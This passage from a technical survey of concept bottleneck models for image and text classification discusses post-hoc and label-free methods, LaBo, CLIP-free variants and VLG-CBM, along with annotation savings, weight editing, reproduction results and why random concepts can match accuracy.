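| Task | Training images | Full annotation | Post-hoc CBM | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 2,000 | 16,000 | 800 | 20-fold |
| Birds | 5,994 | 671,328 | 11,200 | 60-fold |
| HAM10000 | about 8,000 | about 64,000 | 800 | 80-fold |

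A new project needs no new concept labels if another dataset already has them, as Derm7pt does for skin lesions. It also needs none if it takes its concepts from text.

These estimates leave out the work of finding the examples. If one photograph in ten shows a concept, a worker has to check about 500 to find 50 positive examples. For birds, this would reduce the saving from 60-fold to 12-fold. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided this work because they took their examples from datasets that were already labelled.

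They also trained an ordinary CBM jointly on the bird data, using the same frozen backbone, and found that it needed about 20 times as many annotations to match the post-hoc model. That is about 224,000 labels instead of 11,200, or the equivalent of 2,000 fully annotated photographs. With every label available, the ordinary CBM identified 62.9% of the birds, compared with 58.8% for the post-hoc CBM and 61.2% for the original network.

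### Editing the weights

A user who notices an implausible weight can change it once for all images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on photographs from MetaShift, using training and test sets that differed by design. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but no test photograph of a table did.

Pruning sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. This can lower the total for "table" compared with the other classes, so the researchers also tried rescaling the remaining weights to add up to the sum before pruning. If the weights for "table" are 2 for "dog", 1 for "wood" and 1 for "legs", pruning removes the 2 and rescaling doubles the other weights to 2 each.

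The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over ten scenarios. The last column shows the accuracy after further training on images from the test setting.

| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| With residual | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

Pruning and rescaling achieved 46% of the gain from further training in the concept-only model, but only 27% in the hybrid, probably because the residual still receives information about the dog, which pruning a concept weight can't remove.

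In these tests, the researchers knew which concept to delete. For a user study, they recruited 30 volunteers, aiming for people who work in machine learning, and gave them nine scenarios. In each scenario, the volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and deleted those they thought would cause mistakes. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario.

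Deleting the concepts the volunteers chose raised the concept-only model's accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, while a greedy search that used the test results reached 74.0%. The hybrid gained almost as much from the volunteers' choices, rising from 64.2% to 73.6%. In the concept-only model, accuracy on keyboards, which had always appeared with cats in training, rose from 52% to 79%, but accuracy on televisions photographed with fireplaces rose only from 42% to 46%.

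### What the reproduction confirmed

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* repeated these experiments. They broadly confirmed that post-hoc CBMs preserve the original network's performance and don't need labelled concept datasets, but they could not confirm the benefits of editing. Pruning changed accuracy from 86.37% to 86.39%, and rescaling gave no further improvement. In their own user study, participants' deletions lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%, slightly below the 74.1% from random deletions.

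Even the greedy search, which chooses deletions by their measured effect, lowered accuracy to 74.7%, so participants had little chance of finding helpful deletions. The unedited models also started well above the original study's 65.6% and 62.0%, which suggests the two teams trained or measured their models differently. Midavaine and colleagues list missing code and details among the difficulties. Their results are a good reason not to rely on the reported gains from editing, but they don't show why the two studies' results differ.

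In a later paper, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra retrain the model after experts remove unwanted concepts. They use the experts' choices to create extra labels for individual images, which guide the retraining. They report that this significantly outperforms earlier retraining methods on post-hoc CBMs and one other design.

Midavaine and colleagues also extended the method to sound, with mixed results. On recordings of city noises, the model using concepts from text reached 55.8% accuracy without the residual and 60.3% with it, compared with 61.3% for the original model. On ESC-50, another sound collection, it reached only 28.0% with or without the residual, compared with 67.0% for the original. A linear residual can in principle reproduce any linear classifier that uses the same embedding. If the original classifier was linear, the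 residual could therefore have closed the gap even with an incomplete concept list, and the problem was probably how it was trained.

### The same name, a different direction

A direction learned for a concept on one kind of image may not represent that concept on another. The support vector machine uses whatever separates the examples with the concept from those without it. If most of the examples of "black wings" show birds in flight, the direction may partly encode sky, and a black-winged bird on a lawn will then get too low a score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that directions can inherit biases from the concept dataset, but their main results measure task performance and don't test whether the concept scores are right on the task's images.

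A hundred examples are also few for the bird backbone's vectors, which have 512 numbers per image. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 100 points into two groups, however they are labelled, so a perfect fit to the examples is no evidence that a direction encodes the concept. Testing that requires other labelled images, preferably from the task itself.

Another possible check is to map where in the image a score comes from. When Midavaine and colleagues did this, the maps highlighted the whole object instead of the relevant part. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes drawing such maps for post-hoc CBMs by weighting the backbone's feature maps with the concept's vector.

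Ramaswamy and colleagues compared concept directions learned from ADE20k and Pascal, two of the datasets within Broden. They used the same scene-recognition network for both and chose 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the combined data. The directions identified their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the cosine between the two directions for the same concept averaged only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock". They suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

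Two quite different vectors can rank images similarly if the features are correlated, so a low cosine doesn't prove that the borrowed scores are wrong. But *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tested concept accuracy on an artificial dataset with known concept values. It fell from 98% on visually different source images to 77% on the task's images, while task accuracy stayed at 100%.

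## Label-free bottlenecks: concept lists written by language models

Post-hoc CBMs can take concept phrases from ConceptNet, which covers everyday words such as "cat" far better than the names of bird species. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) built a bird classifier from ConceptNet phrases, and it identified 2.19% of the birds. With phrases from the language model GPT-3, the same method identified 74.31%. Their label-free CBM does not need people to choose the concepts or label them in images.

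### Writing and filtering the list

Oikarinen and colleagues ask GPT-3 three questions about each class: which features matter most for recognising it, what usually appears near it, and which broader categories it belongs to.

Each request starts with two worked examples. The request for features gives sample answers for a goldfish and a beer glass, and GPT-3 then lists features of a scuba diver, such as "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank". The researchers run each request twice and pool the answers for all classes. For birds, they use only the request for features.

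Five filters then shorten the list. The table shows their effect on a list for CIFAR-10, which started with 177 entries.

| Filter | What it removes | Examples | Entries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Entries of more than 30 characters | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" | 174 |
| Class names | Entries with a text similarity above 0.85 to any class name | "a car", "vehicle", "a horse" | 164 |
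| Duplicates | Entries with a text similarity above 0.9 to one already listed | "4 wheels", because of "four wheels" | 154 |
| Presence | Entries whose five highest CLIP scores in the training images have a low average | "passengers", "legs" | 147 |
| Trainability | Entries whose trained scores differ too much from CLIP's | "a wheel", "a coffee mug" | 142 |

To remove concepts that don't appear in the training images, the presence filter drops those that CLIP scores low. This can also remove concepts that do appear, such as "legs" in a dataset full of horses, deer and dogs. CLIP gives lower scores to small images, so the cut-off had to vary from 0.25 for CIFAR to 0.28 for ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

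The filters make the model easier to read but not more accurate. The CIFAR-10 model scored 86.26% with all five and 86.56% with none.

Later methods still use this recipe. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) sends two of the three requests to GPT-4 and keeps the 30-character limit. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generates five lists for CIFAR-100, which average 26.42 entries per class before filtering and 17.49 after. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) adds a filter that deletes any phrase containing a class name, and *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds one that removes about a fifth of the entries, such as "object" and "entity", for being too general.

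### Copying CLIP's scores

Oikarinen and colleagues use CLIP to score every entry on every training image. This gives a matrix P with one row per image and one column per entry:

P_ij = E_I(x_i) · E_T(t_j),

where E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders. They then train a linear layer that turns the backbone's features into one score per entry. The backbone can be any image network, and it stays fixed.

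Let q_j be the layer's scores for entry j on all the training images, and P_j the matching column of P. Training maximises the sum over all entries of

sim(t_j, q_j) = (q̄_j³ · P̄_j³) / (‖q̄_j³‖ ‖P̄_j³‖).

The bar means the scores have been shifted and scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cube applies to each number separately. The result is a cosine between −1 and 1. Cubing gives images with extreme scores much more weight, so the layer learns mainly from the clearest examples by CLIP score. An image three standard deviations above the mean in both columns adds 27 × 27 = 729 to the numerator, while an image one standard deviation above in both adds 1.

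After training, the last filter removes every concept for which the similarity between the layer's output and CLIP's scores on held-out images is below 0.45. This only tests agreement with CLIP, so a concept that CLIP scores wrongly will pass if the layer reproduces the mistake.

The final layer is linear and uses nearly the same sparsity penalty as the post-hoc CBM. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty's strength to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. To explain a prediction, they multiply each standardised concept score by its weight.

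### From "automobile" to its weights

The second filter removed "a car", "car", "cars" and "vehicle" from the pooled CIFAR-10 list because they were too close to "automobile". The third filter removed "4 wheels" and kept "four wheels". The concepts "passengers", "several seats inside" and "windows all around" were removed because of their low CLIP scores, and "a wheel" failed the final test.

In the finished model, "four wheels" and "a steering wheel" have the largest weights for "automobile". "A cab for the driver" has a smaller positive weight, and "a tail" has a negative one. If a photograph's score for "four wheels" is two standard deviations above average and the weight is 0.5, that concept adds 1 to the total for "automobile".

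In a model trained without the filters, the three largest weights were for "cars", "car" and "a car", so the explanation only restated the prediction. The filtered model's explanation reads much better, but it includes a steering wheel, which is rarely visible in a photograph 32 pixels wide. That concept's weight may well come from how close the phrase is to "car" in CLIP's text embedding, as with "thorns" for roses in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' work.

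### Accuracy and the cost of sparsity

The table gives accuracy in percent. Places365 is a collection of photographs of scenes. The dense model has no sparsity penalty.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 128 | 824 | 211 | 2,202 | 4,505 |
| Original network | 88.8 | 70.1 | 76.7 | 48.6 | 76.1 |
| Original network, sparse last layer | 83.0 | 58.3 | 76.0 | 38.5 | 74.4 |
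| Label-free CBM, dense | 87.5 | 67.9 | 74.3 | 48.3 | 74.1 |
| Label-free CBM, sparse | 86.4 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 43.7 | 72.0 |

On ImageNet, the concept layer lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, and sparsity lowers it by another two. On Places365, nearly all of the loss comes from sparsity. But the dense model is not a good alternative, because its ten largest contributions account for almost none of a prediction.

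Oikarinen and colleagues also compare their bird result with the 59.6% they quote for a post-hoc CBM that used expert concepts. They say both models use the same backbone, but it identified 76.7% of the birds in their experiments and 61.2% in those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. Most of the difference between the two CBMs' results is therefore probably not due to the concepts.

A model built on a second concept list from GPT-3 had almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the first, 71.89% against 71.95%, but the two models' explanations for the same image sometimes used different concepts. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which explanation is right.

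The ImageNet list is long but incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues found mistakes that occurred because no entry distinguished two similar classes, such as the barn spider and the European garden spider. The fine patterns that separate such classes can be hard to put into words. The researchers note that adding concepts could often fix these mistakes, but this requires retraining both layers.

They fixed other mistakes by hand. For example, the model gave too little weight to "made of rope or string", a suitable concept for telling a hamper from a shopping basket. Five such edits corrected the predictions for 38 validation images and made 17 correct predictions wrong.

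### LaBo: fifty phrases per class

LaBo, the system in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), takes the opposite approach to list length. It asks GPT-3 to describe each class's appearance, colour, pattern and shape, and collects 500 sentences per class for about $0.20. A smaller language model, T5, then splits the sentences into phrases, so that "The hen is brown and has a white chest" should yield "brown" and "white chest". Finally, LaBo removes class names, changing "leaves of the orange dahlia" to "leaves of the flower".

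From the resulting candidates S_y for class y, LaBo selects a set C_y, usually of 50 phrases, that maximises

F(C_y) = α Σ_{c in C_y} D(c) + β Σ_{c₁ in S_y} max_{c₂ in C_y} cos(c₁, c₂).

The first term rewards phrases that discriminate between classes. LaBo averages CLIP's score for a phrase over the training images of each class, then divides by the sum of these averages to get a share p(y | c) for each class. Then

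D(c) = Σ_y p(y | c) log p(y | c),

which is higher when a few classes have most of the share. With two classes, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.33, while equal shares give −0.69.

The second term rewards coverage by summing each candidate's similarity to the closest selected phrase, so a second phrase about brown feathers adds little if the set already has one. LaBo builds the set greedily, adding the phrase that raises F most at each step.

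Yang and colleagues intend D to favour phrases that fit class y and few others, but the formula doesn't require y to have the largest share. A phrase in the horse list that fits only trucks would also get a high value. This may be why one of the three highest-weighted phrases for "horse" on CIFAR-10 is "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", and why one for "frog" mentions two short, sharp horns. CIFAR-10 also has truck and deer classes.

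LaBo uses CLIP's scores directly as concept scores, so only the class-concept weights need training. Each weight starts higher if GPT-3 wrote the phrase for that class. A softmax keeps all the weights positive, so no phrase can count directly against a class, whereas in the label-free CBM "a tail" counts against "automobile". No weight is exactly zero either, so a prediction on ImageNet depends on all 50,000 phrases.

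### LaBo with few and many photographs

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear classifier trained on features from the same CLIP image encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent for the linear classifier, then for LaBo. The average covers 11 datasets.

| Dataset | LaBo phrases | 1 image per class | 16 images per class | All training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 42.3 / 51.1 | 75.1 / 72.6 | 83.9 / 84.0 |
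| Birds | 10,000 | 47.7 / 54.2 | 83.7 / 80.7 | 84.5 / 81.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 62.4 / 91.1 | 95.9 / 94.9 | 98.1 / 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 39.3 / 62.7 | 80.2 / 77.7 | 87.5 / 86.0 |
| Average | | 51.7 / 63.4 | 81.5 / 79.1 | 87.4 / 85.7 |

LaBo is far better with one image per class, and the linear classifier is slightly ahead from four images on. Some of LaBo's early advantage comes from using text at all, since the linear classifier doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the descriptions from that of matching images with text. On flowers, LaBo is worse even with one image per class (82.1% against 88.1%), which Yang and colleagues attribute to GPT-3 producing mostly non-visual facts about flowers.

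The quality of the list matters much less when there are plenty of training images. Phrases from the smallest version of GPT-3 gave 83.96% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.97% for the largest version and 84.07% for phrases from Wikipedia. With one image per class, accuracy was eight points lower with the smallest version than with the largest.

These accuracies aren't directly comparable with the label-free CBM's, because LaBo's default image encoder is much stronger. With the smaller encoder that Oikarinen and colleagues used for CIFAR, LaBo reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on CIFAR-100, while the label-free CBM reached 86.4% and 65.1%. But LaBo used four to six times as many concepts and had no sparsity penalty.

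*AnyBottle* (2026) argues that annotation-free CBMs generally have more concepts than they need. With smaller concept sets, its accuracy stayed close to that of an unconstrained classifier on six image and two text datasets. However, it draws its concepts from the network's own features rather than from a language model.

### How an entry can fail

Some entries describe nothing visible. For example, one of the top LaBo phrases for the arctic tern is "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia". CLIP can still produce a useful score for this phrase, probably because texts about terns mention these places. The score then serves as a substitute for the class name.

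Other entries are false. LaBo's phrases for the Barberton daisy include the scientific name of the dandelion. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about a dahlia called "bishop of llandaff" without mentioning that it was a flower, it described a bishop. Training doesn't reliably remove false entries, because a phrase's weight depends on whether its CLIP score helps separate the classes, not on whether the phrase is true.

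A listed concept can also restate the class name, as "cars" does for the class "automobile". Filters catch such concepts, but designers who want only accuracy have no reason to apply them. When Yang and colleagues left class names in the concept phrases, accuracy rose on all five datasets they tested, by up to 1.8 points.

Finally, a phrase can describe something visible and still get the wrong score. The label-free CBM gave a photograph of a strainer a score of 2.70 for "a hat" and classified it as a poke bonnet, a type of hat. Setting that score to zero corrected the classification. Filtering the concept list could not have prevented this error, because the phrase itself was fine.

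Both teams asked crowd workers to judge the concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues showed them the ten ImageNet photographs with the highest scores for each of the 4,505 concepts. The workers rated how strongly they agreed that the phrase matched the photographs, and the average was 3.91 on a five-point scale. Units in the original network, with descriptions chosen using CLIP, averaged 3.65. Four of the researchers also rated a sample without knowing which model each unit came from, and their averages were 3.66 for the concepts and 3.30 for the original network's units.

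Yang and colleagues took the five highest-weighted phrases for each of 20 classes per dataset and asked workers to pick the photographs that each phrase described. On average, workers picked 24.0% of the photographs of the class the phrase was meant to describe, but only 14.1% of the ten photographs that CLIP scored highest. The figures for the other ten datasets imply that the ImageNet results were about 51% and 35%, the best of the eleven.

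The 14.1% score is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the phrases are largely factual and that CLIP can recognise them. Small, blurry CIFAR images partly explain the low score. LaBo's selection objective also lowered it, since randomly chosen phrases scored 22.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the objective favours more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match.

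The two studies used different questions, so they don't show that one system's concepts are better. Both tested the scores only on the highest-scoring photographs. A worker who sees ten photographs of hats can't tell how many other photographs of hats got a low score. Counting those requires labels for a whole test set, and later studies have compared CLIP's labels with human ones in this way.

### What "label-free" leaves out

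"Label-free" means only that these systems need no concept labels. The label-free CBM and LaBo both need class names to write the concept list and class labels to train the final layer, and LaBo also uses class labels to select its phrases. The backbones that the label-free CBM used for ImageNet and birds had already been trained on labelled photographs of the same classes.

Oikarinen and colleagues set their cut-offs by hand, through trial and error, and Yang and colleagues manually split 500 sentences into phrases to train T5.

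CLIP, which learned from images and the text people had written to go with them, now does the concept labelling. A new project doesn't have to collect that text, but the text covers some subjects far better than others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend an original or post-hoc CBM for specialised data, such as medical images, when expert labels exist. They also suggest that experts could check automatic lists for missing concepts.

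### Doing without CLIP

A label-free CBM relies on CLIP's scores to explain its backbone, so CLIP's errors carry over into the explanation. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2026) introduces a method that avoids CLIP by connecting any trained image classifier to an ordinary text encoder.

The method leaves the classifier and the text encoder fixed and trains a small network to map the classifier's features for an image to a vector f̃ in the text encoder's space. The text encoder also embeds a phrase for each class, such as "an image of a goldfish", and these embeddings form the rows of a matrix U. The products f̃Uᵀ are the new class scores. Training makes the resulting probabilities match those of the original classifier, so it needs images but no labels beyond those used to train the classifier.

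Any other word can now get a score too. Sammani and colleagues embed 20,000 common English words, after removing class names, synonyms and broader categories, to form a matrix C. The concept scores are f̃Cᵀ. The weights linking concepts to classes are CUᵀ, the similarities between the words and the class phrases, so the final layer needs no training either. The whole model is

S = f̃ CᵀC Uᵀ.

If CᵀC were the identity matrix, the concepts would cancel out and the class scores would be f̃Uᵀ, the same as without the concepts. Because there are 20,000 varied words and only 384 dimensions, the concept scores can preserve all the information in f̃. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the words describe the image.

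On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 classifier dropped from 76.1% to 73.9% after conversion, and the best of the 40 converted classifiers reached 86.4%. Sammani and colleagues compare the 73.9% with 67.5% for a label-free CBM and 68.9% for LaBo, both built on CLIP's version of ResNet-50, but a classifier trained on ImageNet labels has an advantage on ImageNet. The dense label-free CBM that Oikarinen and colleagues built on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 reached 74.1%, so replacing CLIP doesn't seem to have improved accuracy much, if at all. The conversion did remove the need for CLIP and for training the last layer.

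The scores affect the answers. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, setting the scores of five relevant concepts per class to zero lowered accuracy by about 20 points. There is less evidence that the scores are right. The connecting network is trained only on images and class phrases, so the score for "whiskers" depends on where the text encoder places that word relative to the class phrases. Sammani and colleagues compared the highest-scoring concepts with CLIP's and found substantial agreement, but did not compare them with human labels.

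The text encoder also introduces mistakes. For the class "drake", a male duck, the concepts include "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the encoder associates the word more strongly with Drake the musician. Sammani and colleagues report that such words contribute only about 0.01% of the total score. The encoder was trained on more than a billion pairs of texts, so this method also relies on a large amount of human writing.

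They also found that the common words scored two to three points higher than a list written by a language model, and they attribute the gap to false associations in the generated list. If that list was the one used in the label-free CBM, it was less than a quarter as long as the list of common words, which could also explain the gap.

### Bottlenecks for text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) apply the same approach to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. For each class, they give ChatGPT four example concepts and ask for 30 to 100 more. The examples for negative reviews of businesses on Yelp include "Overpriced" and "Unappetizing food". A sentence encoder, instead of CLIP, scores how well each concept fits each text.

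Using a sentence encoder made it feasible to label large datasets. DBpedia has 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts, so asking a language model about every pair of text and concept would take about 267 million queries. The sentence encoder finished in under two hours.

Before training, Sun and colleagues "correct" the scores by setting a concept's score to zero if it is negative or if ChatGPT wrote the concept for a class other than the text's own. The table gives accuracy in percent with and without this step, using the language model RoBERTa as the backbone. The datasets contain film reviews, Yelp reviews, news stories and encyclopedia entries.

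| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without a bottleneck | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Bottleneck, uncorrected scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Bottleneck, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |

The correction nearly closes the gap, but it does so by using the class label to change the concept labels. If a customer praises the generous portions in a negative review, the training label for "generous portion sizes" becomes zero. The majority vote within each bird species similarly made the concept labels depend on the class.

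The trained model can recognise praise in a review it classifies as negative. One customer loved the lobster tails but complained about the price, and the model classified the review as negative. When Sun and colleagues disabled the concept "overpriced", the prediction became positive, and the dominant concepts were now "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes". The same edit changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about high prices.

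Crowd workers rated the match between concepts and their highest-scoring texts at 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a model whose labels came from the language model Llama 3. But the workers saw only the five most strongly activated concepts per dataset, and even such concepts include clear mistakes. For example, the text with the highest score for "clever and unexpected humor" comes from a review complaining that a film relies on knees in the crotch and spit in the eye.

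Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text. No list of concepts could cover everything needed to choose the next word, so they added unlabelled units next to the concepts, as in a hybrid CBM. To stop these units from duplicating the concepts, they trained a linear classifier to predict the concepts from the units, and trained the units to make it fail.

They tested this by setting one concept to a high value and checking whether the generated text matched it. On AG News, the success rate was 85% with the extra training and 52% without it. On DBpedia, the rates were 76% and 21%. This is good evidence that the training gives the named concepts more control. It doesn't prove that the unlabelled units contain no concept information, because a linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

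The generation experiments used the datasets' class labels as the concepts, so they were not label-free. The generated text was also somewhat less fluent. Its perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability, was 13.0 on Yelp, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) still compares its method with this work on AG News. It notes that many text bottlenecks depend on a fixed or generated concept list, or on a single concept layer near the output.

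## Vision-language-guided bottlenecks and the problem of random concepts

The label-free CBM and LaBo both take their concepts from GPT-3 and reach high accuracy. Classifiers can do nearly as well with lists of concepts that describe nothing in the images, so accuracy alone can't show that GPT-3's concepts are relevant. Researchers have therefore looked for designs and measures that distinguish relevant lists from meaningless ones.

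### Waffles, Roman law and random numbers

Adding GPT-3's descriptions to class names improves CLIP's classification without any training. The user compares a photograph with several prompts for each class, such as "a waffle, which has a round shape", and averages the scores. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% with the class name alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text.

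This system isn't a CBM, because every prompt still contains the class name. The improvement seems to come mostly from averaging over several wordings, but the content of the descriptions has some effect, since accuracy fell to 55.03% when Roth and colleagues swapped whole lists of descriptions between classes.

In a more direct test, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, gave a linear classifier only CLIP's scores for a set of phrases. On birds, 512 phrases made of one to five random English words worked as well as 512 attributes from GPT-3, and 256 random phrases were not much worse. With 64 phrases, the random words did much worse than the GPT-3 attributes. Phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings" did better than random words in small sets but worse in large ones, probably because their scores largely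 repeat each other.

Tapli and colleagues built CBMs for ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, from two irrelevant lists. One contained words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "formularies". The other contained 2,500 random strings, such as "ukwnyhilecetox". Both gave an accuracy above 85%. Hardly any of the photographs can show a magistrate, so the true value of that concept gives almost no information about the class, and nearly everything its score contributes is leakage.

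Schmalwasser and colleagues filled the concept layer with random directions instead of concepts described in words, and trained only the final layer. On CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck as they added more random directions. CBMs with the same number of real concepts, taken from Broden, ConceptNet or GPT-3, did only marginally better. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, bird images and artificial images. They also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the backbone's features from the scores on the random directions, and its error fell steadily as the number of directions grew.

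### Why two linear layers can ignore the concepts

Post-hoc and label-free CBMs both have a linear concept layer followed by a linear final layer. If z is the feature vector, W_c the concept layer's matrix and W_F the final layer's matrix, the class scores are W_F W_c z, ignoring constants. Since W_F W_c is itself a single matrix, one linear layer could compute anything the two layers compute together.

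Suppose the backbone gives two features, z₁ and z₂, and a classifier trained directly on them computes the total for "grackle" as z₁ − z₂. A CBM has two meaningless concepts instead:

"fifth" = 2z₁ + z₂

"handle" = z₁ + z₂

The rows of W_c are therefore (2, 1) and (1, 1). If the final layer gives "fifth" a weight of 2 and "handle" a weight of −3, then

(2, −3) · W_c = (2·2 − 3·1, 2·1 − 3·1) = (1, −1),

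which are the weights of the direct classifier. For a photograph with features (3, 1), the concept scores are 7 and 4, and the total is 14 − 12 = 2, the same as 3 − 1. The CBM's explanation would be that "fifth" added 14 and "handle" subtracted 12. The arithmetic is right, but it says nothing about the bird.

Tapli and colleagues conclude that a purely linear CBM behaves independently of its concept set, but this is true only if the set has enough different directions. If "fifth" is the only concept, photographs with features (3, 1) and (2, 3) both score 7 on it, although the direct classifier gives them totals of 2 and −1. The layers still merge into one matrix, but no weight on "fifth" can separate the photographs. This is consistent with the failure of random words in small sets.

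The concept scores can still be correct despite the collapse. A linear layer can detect black wings correctly, and multiplying its output by another matrix doesn't change that. The problem is that a CBM with meaningless scores can reach the same accuracy as one with correct scores.

### How many random concepts are enough

A theorem by Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, describes how the error falls as random concepts are added. Let d be the number of features, k the number of random concepts and w the weights of a direct linear classifier for one class. Then the expected squared error satisfies

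E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d.

The error is the squared difference between the direct classifier's total and the best approximation computed from the random scores. E(k) is the average of this error over the photographs and over random draws of the concept layer. The factor λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 128 random concepts lower the bound by a quarter, and 512 random concepts reduce it to zero.

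The theorem assumes that the concept layer's weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, that both layers are linear, that the features vary in every direction, and that the final layer can use every score. The proof uses the fact that k random directions capture, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of w. The bound applies to errors in the totals, and the right class can still have the highest total when that total is slightly off, so accuracy can be high well before k reaches d.

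Yan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embeddings of random words are nearly at right angles to each other, although phrases don't give independent random directions. Any 512 linearly independent directions preserve all 512 numbers in an embedding, whether or not they are at right angles.

Fewer random directions are enough if the features don't vary freely. For example, if z₂ is always twice z₁, then "fifth" equals 4z₁, and a weight of −1/4 on this one concept reproduces z₁ − z₂ exactly. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, in general, if the features lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions and the backbone classifier is linear, m random directions are enough, however large d is.

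Real features are more likely to lie near a curved surface. A version of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma covers that case, showing that random projections approximately preserve the distances between points on the surface. The number of directions needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, m, but only with the logarithm of the feature space's dimension, d. The surface must be smooth and have no sharp bends, and recovering the features may take a more flexible final classifier than a linear layer.

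### Labels from an object detector

Srivastava and colleagues wanted concept scores that depend on something visible in the image. Their model, VLG-CBM, gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes an image and a list of phrases and returns a bounding box and a confidence value for each match.

GPT-3 writes the concepts for each class, as in the label-free CBM. For each training image, the researchers give the detector the concepts for that image's class and keep the boxes with a confidence above 0.15. A concept is labelled 1 for an image if it has a box there and 0 otherwise. The researchers delete concepts that never get a box, which should remove entries such as "loud music", an example from the label-free CBM.

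A linear concept layer on top of a frozen backbone then learns to predict these labels. Some of its training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's concept. The crops hardly affect accuracy. The bird model scored 75.83% with a cropping probability of 0.2 and 75.73% without cropping.

A box ties a label to part of the image, but the labels also depend on the class. Suppose GPT-3 lists "glossy black feathers" for grackles but not for crows. The detector then never receives this phrase for a photograph of a crow, so every crow gets a 0, even if its feathers are glossy and black. As with Koh and colleagues' species-level labels, the concept layer can lower its loss by recognising the species instead of the feathers. The detector's mistakes add further errors to the labels.

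### Accuracy with five concepts per class

If a large number of random concepts can reproduce any linear classifier, one remedy is to limit how many concepts each class can use. Srivastava and colleagues measure this with the number of effective concepts (NEC):

NEC = (1/C) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{wᵢⱼ ≠ 0},

where C is the number of classes and wᵢⱼ is the final layer's weight for class i and concept j. A model with 200 species and 1,000 non-zero weights has an NEC of 5. This is an average, so some species can use more than five concepts.

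To reach a chosen NEC, they train the final layer with a series of sparsity penalties and keep the version whose NEC is closest to the target. They then set the smallest weights to zero until the NEC matches the target exactly. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, because a person can easily inspect five concepts.

The table gives accuracy in percent at that limit. The random layer has between 512 and 4,096 untrained concepts, depending on the dataset. LaBo works only with CLIP backbones.

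| Dataset | Backbone | Random layer | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55 | 78.69 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.52 | 44.82 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04 | 24.27 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| Birds | CLIP | 25.37 | 41.97 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet | 41.49 | – | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| Birds | Trained on birds | 68.91 | – | 53.51 | 75.79 |

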